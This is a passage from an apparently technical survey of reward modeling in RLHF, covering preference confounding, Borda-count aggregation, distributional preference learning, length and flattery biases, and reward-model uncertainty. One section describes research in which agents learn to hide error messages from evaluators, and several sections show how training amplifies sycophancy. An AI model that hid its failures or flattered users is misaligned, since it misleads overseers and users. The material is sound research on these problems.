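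Averaging the scores from two versions of a person favors the version with the more extreme scores. In the student's case, criticizing twice averages 8 across the two sets of standards and praising twice averages 13, so the altered student's preference prevails over the original's. Bradley-Terry scores make this worse, because only differences between them have meaning, and the labels don't put the two versions on the same scale.

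Asking all versions to agree avoids these comparisons. Kanwal and Tran object that this would often recommend doing nothing, and that an AI system can't avoid influencing its users anyway. They propose instead to maximize an estimate of the person's well-being within limits on how the system may change them. One limit is

dissatisfaction of the final self with what happened ≤ ε,

where ε is a tolerance that someone has to set. Others restrict conflict between a person's short-term wants and long-term values, and guard against manipulation. The final self's approval has the weakness just described, so the limits on manipulation would have to do most of the work, and those are the hardest to define. The proposal is a sketch, and Kanwal and Tran have not tested it.

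Carroll and colleagues doubt that any objective will settle the question, but they note that people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves. Developers can at least measure how much they are changing their users. They could randomly assign some users to a different version of a chatbot, as Kirk and colleagues did, and later ask everyone to judge the same responses. A difference between the groups' judgments would reveal an influence that can't be detected from either group's ratings alone.

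## Hidden variables that distort comparison labels

Random assignment can reveal a chatbot's influence because it has nothing to do with who the users are. Most preference data lack this advantage. People often write their own prompts and then choose between the responses, so their aims affect both what they judge and how they judge it. In a causal diagram, the user's aim would have two routes to the label:

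- aim → prompt → responses → choice
- aim → choice

This makes the aim a confounder. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of medical experts who ask about niche topics, receive responses full of jargon and also tend to prefer such responses. To put numbers on this, suppose that 80% of experts prefer a technical answer to a plain one, whatever the question, and that only 20% of other users do. The two groups are the same size, but they ask different questions:

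| | Specialist questions | Everyday questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share that come from experts | 90% | 10% |
| Share of labels that favor the technical answer | 74% | 26% |
| Share if all users judged the answers | 50% | 50% |

A reward model trained on these labels learns to score technical answers higher on specialist questions. On new data from the same users, it predicts preferences as well as any model can without knowing who is asking. But in this example, the question doesn't affect anyone's preference. If people without medical training start asking about their own scan results, the model will steer the chatbot toward technical answers that 80% of them don't want.

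### Predicting choices that nobody has made

RLHF always takes a reward model beyond its data, because the policy writes new responses as it changes. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore treat reward modeling as a problem of causal inference. They suppose that each person has a choice they would make on every possible pair of responses, though they will only ever see a few. The developer wants to know what share of all people would choose A over B. The data contain only the choices of the people who judged that pair. The two shares are equal under three conditions:

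- Consistency: the label records the choice that the person would make on that pair.
- Unconfoundedness: which prompts and responses people judge is unrelated to what they would choose.
- Positivity: every prompt and pair of responses had some chance of appearing in the data.

If the developer records each user's aim, unconfoundedness and positivity need to hold only among users who share an aim. This version of positivity is called overlap. In the medical example, overlap requires that experts and other users have each judged both kinds of question.

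No dataset can cover every possible text, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar assume that a limited set of features, such as accuracy and tone, accounts for everything in the text that affects the choice. Positivity then applies to combinations of features instead of exact texts. If every formal response in the data answers a question about work, there is no way to tell from the data whether people like formality in general or only in answers about work. Surface features such as length cause the same problem.

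They tested how much a near-violation matters, using ratings from UltraFeedback. They computed the labels from a known formula, one-quarter truthfulness plus three-quarters instruction-following, and varied how closely the two qualities went together in the training pairs. Each reward model then judged new pairs of the same kind, and pairs in which one response was more truthful but the other followed instructions better:

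| Correlation in the training pairs | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new pairs of the same kind | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy when the two qualities conflict | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

When two qualities are strongly correlated, they rarely conflict, so the model has few examples from which to learn which matters more. If the differences in quality follow a bell curve, the two conflict in half of all pairs when they are uncorrelated, but in only 14% when the correlation is 0.9. More data would eventually solve this, because some conflicting pairs still appear. The problem is realistic, since the correlation is 0.63 in the full UltraFeedback dataset. A developer who tested only on similarly correlated pairs would miss most of the resulting errors.

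### When a user's aim shapes the prompt

Their main case study uses Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. In one part, annotators mostly asked for ordinary assistance and chose the more helpful response. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful behavior and chose the less harmful response. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, had already used GPT-3.5 to supply the missing combinations, such as which response to a harmful request is more helpful.

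With these extra labels, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could control how often the annotator's aim matched the type of prompt. At 50% the two are unrelated, and at 100% they match every time, as in the original data. Each training set had 30,000 comparisons and included the annotator's aim but not the type of prompt. The researchers compared three designs, all built on the fixed internal representations of Llama 3 8B:

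- Base: one network receives the text's representation together with the aim, and returns a score.
- Multihead: a shared network extracts features from the text without receiving the aim. Two separate output networks, one for each aim, then turn these features into scores.
- Adversarial: this adds to the multihead design a network that tries to guess the aim from the shared features. Training adjusts the features so that they predict choices well but make the aim hard to guess, which should remove information about the type of prompt.

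The table shows accuracy on mismatched pairs, where a helpfulness-minded annotator judges responses to a harmful request or a harmlessness-minded one judges responses to an ordinary request:

| Training pairs in which aim and prompt match | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 60% | 59.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
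| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

Accuracy on matched pairs moved in the opposite direction, rising from 60.9% to 64.1% for the base design and from 66.3% to 68.4% for the adversarial one as confounding increased from none to complete. An ordinary test on held-out data would therefore have made the most confounded training set look best.

When confounding is complete, the data have no overlap and none of the designs does much better than guessing. When 10% of the training pairs are mismatched, the adversarial design gains 5.4 points and the base design gains 1.0. A better design therefore helps a model learn only when the data contain some overlap.

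GPT-3.5 wrote the labels for the mismatched pairs, and it agreed with the human annotators only 63% of the time when it judged by the same criterion. Matched and mismatched accuracy are therefore hard to compare, and the trend within each column is better evidence. The models were also given each annotator's aim, which real datasets seldom record. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking people for their reasons or inferring their aims from past conversations. They regard random assignment of prompts as the gold standard, but someone who judges answers to another person's question may not know what that person needed.

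### How a mixed population becomes one ranking

Random prompts remove this confounding, but annotators can still disagree for reasons that the data don't record. Siththaranjan and colleagues call these reasons hidden context, which includes who the annotator is, which criterion they apply and passing lapses of judgment. In the original HH-RLHF data, the prompt usually indicated the criterion, so a reward model could learn to judge harmful requests by harmlessness and the rest by helpfulness. Siththaranjan and colleagues relabeled half of the data by the opposite criterion so that the prompt no longer indicated which one applied.

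A Bradley-Terry model then has to fit pooled shares, as it does with labels from different periods. Here P(A,B), the pooled share that favors A over B, averages over contexts instead of dates. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores still rank responses by their average win rate, a voting rule known as the Borda count. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short version of the proof. Assume unlimited data, a separate score for every response, and pairs made up of two independent draws from one pool of responses. At the best fit, a small change in A's score does not change the loss, which requires that

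average over c of σ(r(A) − r(c)) = average over c of P(A,c),

where c is a response drawn from the pool, and a response ties with itself. The right-hand side is A's average win rate. The left-hand side is f(r(A)), where f(t) is the average of σ(t − r(c)). This function is the same for every response and always increases with t, so the response with the higher average win rate must also have the higher score.

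The ranking depends on how often people choose a response, not on how much the choice matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States to pay for college. Suppose that 80% of users slightly prefer an answer without the grant, while the other 20% need the information badly:

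| | Wealthier students (80%) | Low-income students (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of mentioning the grant, compared with leaving it out | −1 | +20 | +3.2 |
| Share choosing the answer without it | 100% | 0% | 80% |

The fitted reward is 1.39 higher for the answer without the grant. A policy that starts with equal probabilities for the two answers and trains with β = 0.5 would then leave the grant out 94% of the time, although mentioning it has the higher average value. If choices are noisy, the labels partly reflect how strong each preference is, because people choose less consistently when they care less. If each student's choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula with the values above, a smaller majority of the labels, 58%, would still favor leaving the grant out, against the low-income students' preference.

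With more than two responses, the Borda count can also rank a response above one that most annotators prefer to it, as in the earlier example where a flaw in C put B ahead of A. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a similar case where 60% of annotators prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 90% prefer B to C. B again comes first, even though A's supporters like it so much that it has the highest average value. Halpern and colleagues say that the Borda count favors broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones, and mention the classic criticism that this rewards blandness. The rule also gives annotators a reason to misreport, since someone who wants A to beat B can lower B's average by marking it as worse than C.

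The scores can still rank responses correctly when there is hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores rank responses by average value if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every response's value. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses the Borda result to show that the scores also rank two responses correctly when every hidden context favors the same one.

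These results assume that each response can have any score, but real reward models compute scores from shared features. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that a model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank A below B even if every annotator prefers A. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) argue in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that richer features can make matters worse, because they also expose more disagreement that no scores can reproduce. In their experiments, models with a medium number of features often fit best. Limited data probably explain much of this, since a model with unlimited data could ignore features that didn't help.

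### Does RLHF respect majorities after all?

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) present a result in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that seems to contradict the example of A, B and C. They assume that exactly one person judges each pair of responses, which is common because labels are expensive. They prove that the Bradley-Terry fit then gives the highest score to any response that beats all the others, and that it recovers the complete ranking if the labels form one. They offer this as an explanation of why RLHF works so well in practice.

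The two results are compatible because they describe the same calculation on different data. When one person judges each pair, every recorded share is either 0% or 100%. A response's average win rate is then the fraction of its comparisons it won, and a response that won all of them must come first. But each "majority" is one person, who may disagree with most of the population.

In the example, suppose that a different person, chosen at random, judges each pair. The possible outcomes are:

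| Outcome in the three labels | Probability |
|---|---|
| A beats both of the others | 36% |
| B beats both of the others | 36% |
| C beats both of the others | 4% |
| The labels form a cycle | 24% |

The theorem guarantees that A comes first in only the first row, although a majority of the population prefers A in all four. Pooling similar prompts does not fix this, because a reward model trained on thousands of them learns roughly what share of people prefer each kind of response, and its ranking moves back toward the population's Borda count. Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental".

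For datasets with several labels per pair, they recommend replacing each pair's labels with the majority verdict before fitting. The scores then rank responses by how many others they beat (the Copeland rule). With 101 people judging each pair in the example, A would come first about 96% of the time. But majority verdicts would make the Pell Grant case worse. Every label would favor leaving the grant out, and the data would no longer show the preferences of the 20% who need it.

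### Predicting a spread of scores

Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, keeps some of this disagreement visible. The model predicts a range of possible scores for each response instead of one number. In one version, it returns a mean μ and a standard deviation s, which describe a bell curve. If an annotator chose A over B, the loss is

−log Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

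where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve falls below x. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that a random draw from A's curve exceeds one from B's. A second version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. Neither needs to know who the annotators were or which criterion they used. The spread represents disagreement that would remain with unlimited data, so it says nothing about whether the model has seen enough examples.

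To measure hidden context across a whole dataset, the researchers calculate the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses' means. In the bell-curve version, this share was 0.89 for models trained only on helpfulness labels, 0.77 for those trained only on harmlessness labels and 0.53 for those trained on both. The lower share for the combined labels shows that the method can detect mixed criteria without being given information about them.

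A developer can also use the spread to be cautious. The researchers scored each response by its 1st percentile, a value that 99% of its predicted scores exceed. They collected 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. In each pair, one chatbot had refused and the other had complied. The table shows how often each preference model favored the harmful response, and how often it correctly picked the more helpful response to ordinary prompts:

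| Preference model and training labels | Favored the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score, harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, both, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, both, ranked by 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, both, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
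| Ten scores, both, ranked by 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The protection comes entirely from the cautious ranking, since the new models did worse than a single score when they ranked answers by mean score. Caution could also backfire in the Pell Grant case. If the model learns that most students mildly dislike reading about the grant and a few value it highly, the answer that mentions it gets a wide spread of scores and a low 1st percentile, so a cautious ranking could reject it.

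A deeper limitation is that the method draws the scores of A and B independently, although the same annotator judges both. Suppose a prompt has two formal and two casual answers. Everyone prefers the more accurate answer within each style, but half of the annotators prefer any formal answer to any casual one, and the other half prefer the reverse. Independent spreads cannot reproduce these choices, because spreads wide enough to explain the split over style would also predict that people sometimes choose the less accurate of two formal answers. A model with a separate set of scores for each group could reproduce these choices. *AllotNet* (2026) lists several methods of this kind. Its own method, for decisions about humanitarian aid, uses recorded background information to combine several sets of weights.

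### When annotators cannot see what the AI did

In the cases so far, annotators knew something the reward model didn't. When annotators judge AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, they may be missing information themselves. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies an agent that installs software for a user. The annotator sees only a log of the results, and the agent can suppress error messages. An empty log could therefore mean that an installation failed and the agent hid the errors, or that the agent never tried to install anything.

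Suppose that an installation works 60% of the time. Success is worth 5 points, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 because nobody knows to repair it, and not trying 0. An evaluator who sees an empty log thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, and so values it at −0.6:

| Behavior | Actual average value | Average value as the evaluator sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 1.0 | 1.0 |
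| Install and hide errors | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Don't try | 0 | −0.6 |

RLHF fits scores to what the evaluator sees, so it trains the agent to hide its errors, even if the agent has no intention to deceive. Hiding errors earns a higher score until evaluators believe that more than 83% of empty logs conceal a failure.

In a second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and the evaluator prefers short logs. But if the evaluator suspects that a missing message means the agent did nothing, training favors long, detailed logs that the evaluator would rather not read.

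Lang and colleagues prove a result for cases where what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. If the policy that looks best is not actually the best, and the best policy does not look best, then the policy trained with RLHF differs from the best policy in at least one of two ways. It makes evaluators overestimate it more, or it gives up real value so that they underestimate it less.

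A developer who knew exactly what evaluators believe could correct for those beliefs. In four small simulated tests, ordinary RLHF never found the best behavior, while a version that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck, because several reward functions with different best policies fitted the choices equally well. Real evaluators' beliefs are also much harder to specify than a simulated evaluator's.

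One proposed remedy is to mix cheap evaluations with expensive ones based on the full record. In the installation example, averaging the two kinds of score would not help much, because showing errors would score higher than hiding them only if more than 81% of the evaluations used the full record. It would be cheaper to investigate a sample of empty logs and tell the evaluators what they usually mean. Once the agent has learned to hide its errors, every empty log means there was a failure, and evaluators who know this would stop rewarding empty logs.

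## Length, formatting and flattery as false signs of quality

Annotators who can't see what an agent did judge it by its log, and people who compare chatbot answers have a milder form of this problem. If they can't check a claim, they may judge an answer by its length, organization or apparent confidence, or by whether it agrees with them. A reward model can learn to give higher scores to answers with these features, and a policy trained on those scores can then produce the features without giving better answers.

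Suppose that the longer answer wins 60% of comparisons. At least three explanations would fit:

- Annotators like length. They would choose the longer of two versions of the same answer even if the extra words added nothing.
- Length accompanies quality. Annotators want complete explanations, which take more words.
- Length accompanies the source. Most of the better answers come from one language model, which also happens to write at length.

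If annotators like length, their labels accurately reflect their preferences, but developers may not want to reward that preference. The other two explanations are cases of confounding, because a response's quality or source affects both its length and whether it is chosen. For example, in synthetic datasets where a strong model always writes the preferred response, any habit of that model can raise the score, whether or not anyone likes it.

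A better estimate of what annotators want would remove the confounding, but the developer would still have to overrule any real preference annotators have for padding or flattery.

### How large the effects are

By 2024, several groups had found that reward models' scores rose with response length and that policies trained with RLHF or DPO became wordier. That year, Sharma and others found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

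Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether such effects persist in five reward models, four of them recent and near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. To test for length bias, they used school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct one of similar length and a padded version of the correct one. The padded answers averaged 477 words, against 171 for the concise ones. A model from 2023 chose the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several of the newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the bias toward long answers, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

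All five models penalized hedging. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with a hedge.

To measure flattery, the researchers added a suggested answer to the user's question. They counted only questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion:

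| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Allen AI, Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | over 99% |

The newer models are better, but even the best favors the user's mistake about a quarter of the time. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) found a similar problem by another method. For each prompt containing a false belief, they generated 64 responses that endorsed it and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the endorsements had the higher average score.

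Their analysis also shows how much training can amplify such a gap. Let p be the share of the reference model's responses to a prompt that endorse the false belief. Under the optimal policy, this share changes by

p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over endorsing responses, m₀ is the same average over correcting ones, and Z is the constant from the earlier formula for the optimal policy. Suppose the reference model endorses the belief 20% of the time and every endorsement scores 0.2 higher than every correction. With β = 0.1, the share rises to 65%. If the reference model never endorses the belief, p is zero and nothing changes, because this calculation only reweights responses that the model already gives.

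Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when people judge answers to their own prompts, since they may hold the mistaken belief in the question. If this is true, it is another reason to have someone other than the prompt writer judge the answers.

LLM judges are also easy to sway. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had another model rewrite responses that a judge had rejected to make them more assertive, wordier or more flattering. Four open-weight judges reversed about 35% of their preferences when comparing responses directly, but only 9% when scoring each response separately from 1 to 7. Separate scores are more stable partly because they are coarser. On pairs of equal quality, they tied 85–93% of the time, compared with 2–7% for direct comparisons by the same judges.

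### Adding length and style as covariates

Chatbot Arena's operators adjust their leaderboard for style by adding extra terms to the Bradley-Terry model. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the log-odds that model A beats model B are

strength(A) − strength(B) + γ · z,

where z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, then normalized. Dividing by the sum makes 40 tokens against 20 count as a much bigger difference than 520 against 500. Similar terms cover headers, lists and bold text. The inputs are the votes and these counts, and the votes are the only training signal.

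The regression coefficient was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is a standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win 56% of votes between equally strong models. When the operators left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so most of the apparent preference for lists came from the length of the answers containing them. With all four features in the regression, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

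In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and tone to the regression. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of their contests, but the tone coefficients were small after controlling for length and formatting. Very negative answers also beat negative ones 65% of the time. One very negative answer flatly denied that Egypt had ever been moved across the Golden Gate Bridge, so some blunt answers may be correct rejections of silly questions. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site has since applied the same method to votes from ordinary chats, to correct for the advantages of the answer on the left and of models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies.

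This method assumes that nothing else connects length with winning, and it can't test that assumption. LMSYS acknowledges the problem and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better.

A simple case shows how an adjustment can remove real quality. Suppose that 80% of long answers and 20% of short ones include a check that catches mistakes. The check is worth 1 point to annotators, and they also have a mild taste for length, worth 0.25 points. Long answers then win 69% of their comparisons with short ones, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.80. A developer who doesn't record whether an answer has a check would attribute all of this to length and subtract 0.80 points from every long answer:

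| Which answer has the check? | Long answer should win, on quality alone | Before the adjustment | After the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the long one | 73% | 78% | 61% |
| Both or neither | 50% | 56% | 37% |
| Only the short one | 27% | 32% | 18% |

The adjustment should have been 0.25 points, because the other 0.55 points were credit for the checks. After the full adjustment, long answers win 51% of comparisons overall, so a test for length bias would show almost none. On quality alone, they should win 64%. An improvement that turns a short answer into a long one now lowers its score if the improvement is worth less than 0.55 points.

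Covariates can also help a developer overrule a real preference. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to choices that Google's Gemma made under the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude. The reward model is built from rubric scores, and each criterion has a visible weight. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive. Penalizing sycophancy instead made the trained models less sensitive to whether users said they liked a text.

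Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it. The penalty equals β · log(m₁/m₀) when this is positive, which gives 0.2 points in the example above. They have not tested it in training. Using it would require a reliable detector of agreement and a way to know that the user's belief is false, since a penalty on all agreement would also penalize the model for agreeing with users who are right.

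### Rewriting a response twice

A developer could isolate the effect of length on a reward model's scores by changing the length of an answer and nothing else. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to make such changes, then compares the reward model's scores. But language models rarely change only one thing. GPT-4o, for instance, tends to correct typos whatever its instructions.

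Their solution is to rewrite the response twice. For a response that has the attribute, the estimated effect is

r(attribute removed, then restored) − r(attribute removed).

If a response lacks the attribute, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it. The comparison is between these two rewrites, so any unrelated changes the rewriter tends to make should cancel out.

In one test, the attribute was whether a film review began with a vowel, which shouldn't affect its score. The researchers added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. One of these scored −7.6. Rewriting it to begin with a consonant also fixed the typos and raised the score to −5.6. Rewriting that version to begin with a vowel again left the score unchanged. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that the vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly shows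 no effect.

The method takes a set of responses, a rewriter and a trained reward model. It measures a bias without removing it, so it provides no training signal. For several leading reward models of 2024, its estimates of the effect of length were much smaller than those from simply comparing long and short responses. Reber and colleagues conclude that much of the reported length bias may be an artifact of such comparisons. They also found that a reward model designed to correct length bias had improved less than it seemed and may have begun to penalize complexity.

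The estimate is provably right on average if the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the change and simply add to the score. But nobody has a perfect rewrite to compare with, so people have to judge whether the rewriter changed only the intended attribute. This is especially difficult for length, because a longer version with no new content is padding, and its score is a poor guide to how the model would score a longer answer that explains more. The method also measures the attribute's effect on the reward model's scores, not on annotators' preferences. To estimate the 0.25 points in the earlier example, a developer would have to show both rewrites to people.

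### Training on counterfactual pairs

Such rewrites can also become training data. If two versions of an answer differ only in length, the developer can label them a tie and add this term to the loss:

−½ log σ(gap) − ½ log σ(−gap).

It is lowest when the two scores are equal. If the longer version contains a mistake, the developer can label the shorter one as chosen. The input is the ordinary dataset plus the constructed pairs, and the new training signal is the developer's judgment. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a related 2024 method by Liu and others, which adds training examples to remove features unrelated to the prompt.

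Fein and colleagues use matched pairs of padded and concise answers to correct a reward model without retraining it. They average the model's internal activations over each group, then subtract one average from the other to get a direction that represents wordiness. They remove the component of the activations along this direction before the model computes a score. In the 2023 model, the correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across all five models fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the corrected models picked the best of 64 responses to each AlpacaEval prompt, the length-adjusted win rate improved for four of the five.

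The same technique reduced the penalty for hedging but failed on flattery, because it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other harm. The models apparently represent "the user is right" and "this agrees with the user" in much the same way.

Training on these pairs cannot test whether the developer labeled them correctly. An expert may find a bare answer and one that defines its terms equally good, but a beginner needs the definitions. If the developer labels such a pair a tie, the model learns to ignore a difference that is useful to beginners.

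### Separating relevant from irrelevant features

All these repairs require someone to name the unwanted feature. CausalRM, which Yang and colleagues introduced in January 2026, tries to avoid this. Its input is an ordinary set of comparison labels. It converts the reward model's internal representation of a response into two lists of numbers, one for features that should determine the score and one for everything else. The training signal has four parts:

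- The first list alone must predict the annotators' choices.
- A separate network tries to predict the choices from the second list, and training adjusts that list to make it fail.
- The two lists together must be enough to reconstruct the original representation.
- A penalty limits how much information each list can carry.

The table compares CausalRM with a standard reward model and with whichever of two earlier methods did better in each row. The figures come from test data of the same kind as the training data:

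| Measure | Standard | Better earlier method | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on mathematics comparisons | 67.9% | 68.3% | 70.1% |
| Accuracy on dialogue comparisons | 70.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Policy's accuracy in mathematics after RLHF | 67.8% | 72.5% | 74.0% |
| Accuracy on dialogue with a planted phrase | 59.2% | 66.8% | 70.6% |

For the last row, the researchers put "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the chosen responses in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in both. The standard model lost 11.4 points compared with training on clean data, while CausalRM lost 1.7. Yang and colleagues call this a test of sycophancy, but the phrase expresses no agreement with anyone's opinion. The result shows that CausalRM can resist a fixed opening, which is much easier than resisting flattery. CausalRM's scores for mathematics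 answers also hardly varied with length, whereas the other models gave longer answers lower scores.

CausalRM assumes that its first list contains what makes a response better, but the labels can't confirm this. Training pushes anything that predicts the annotators' choices out of the second list. If annotators tend to choose longer answers, length also predicts their choices, so training pushes it toward the first list, which sets the score. The limit on information may explain why CausalRM resisted the planted phrase, but it favors features that predict choices efficiently, whether or not those features make a response better.

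### What happens when a policy trains on the corrected scores

A correction that looks successful on a fixed set of responses can still make a policy worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. With the largest penalty, the average response shortened from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. One likely reason is that hedges add length, and reward models already gave them lower scores.

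Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the policy toward another bias or removes real quality, even if the true quality of every response is known. In their proof, the same corrected reward model gets identical test results in four cases, but using it to train four different reference models leads to different outcomes, some better and some worse.

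One published method corrects for length bias by subtracting the typical score for each length. Across five reward models, it cut the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when responses to all AlpacaEval prompts were pooled. However, only comparisons between responses to the same prompt matter when a policy chooses what to write. In those comparisons, all four of the newer reward models scored longer responses lower after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating another.

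It can be hard to predict whether a length penalty will increase or reduce flattery as a side effect. In 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, so penalizing length might encourage flattery. In 1,200 responses from Google's Gemini models, however, *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that longer responses were rated slightly more sycophantic (a correlation of 0.18). Lamparth and colleagues' own length penalty had no significant effect on flattery.

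They recommend using the corrected reward model to train a policy, or at least to select responses, with two or more unrelated reference models. Developers should then measure correctness, length, stated confidence and flattery in the resulting responses. This test would have caught the fall in TriviaQA accuracy, but it can't rule out a shift toward a feature that nobody measured.

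## Estimating how far a reward model can be trusted

Tests for particular biases cover only the features that someone thought to measure. A reward model that reported how wrong each score might be would be a more general safeguard. The probability from a Bradley-Terry model is not a reliable estimate of this error, because it mixes two kinds of uncertainty that call for different remedies.

Suppose a reward model predicts an even split for two pairs of responses. The first pair is a formal and a casual version of a thank-you note. The training data contain thousands of similar choices, on which annotators split evenly. The second pair is two answers to a question about Icelandic inheritance law, and the training data contain nothing like it. The uncertainty about the thank-you notes is aleatoric, so more labels would leave the prediction at 50%. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*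 (2026) compares this kind of uncertainty to the flip of a fair coin. The uncertainty about the legal answers is epistemic, and a few hundred labels might show that 90% of people prefer the first answer. A developer with money for more labels should spend it on the second pair.

The prediction σ(r(A) − r(B)) depends only on the score gap, which is zero for both the thank-you notes and the legal answers. Thousands of labels support the zero gap for the thank-you notes, but the one for the legal answers comes only from how the model happens to extrapolate. A gap of 3 between the legal answers, which gives a predicted probability of 95%, would have been just as poorly supported.

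To separate the two kinds, we need to consider all the reward models that fit the training data about equally well. If p is the probability that one of them gives to A, the variance of the label splits into two parts:

variance of the label = variance of p across models + average of p(1 − p).

The first part is epistemic and the second is aleatoric. If every model gives 50% for the thank-you notes, the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is 0.25. If half of the models give 10% for the legal answers and the other half give 90%, the epistemic part is 0.16 and the aleatoric part is 0.09. In both cases, the average prediction is 50% and the total is 0.25.

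### Ensembles and dropout

The most common way to estimate the epistemic part is to train several reward models on the same comparisons from different random starting points. The ensemble's score is the average of their scores, and the standard deviation measures its uncertainty. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models in the same way and found that their scores for one answer about who created Superman varied widely.

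Reward models with similar test accuracy can disagree about new responses. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models at each size, varying only the random seed, then turned each into five reward models. The largest reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out comparisons of summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. Some of those choices were probably near ties. Reward models that shared a pretraining run agreed more often and tended to overrate the same responses.

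Few developers can afford to pretrain several language models, so most ensembles are built from copies of one. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) describes two ways to make the copies differ. Each copy gets its own random final layer, and each comparison is either counted twice or dropped from that copy's training data, with equal probability.

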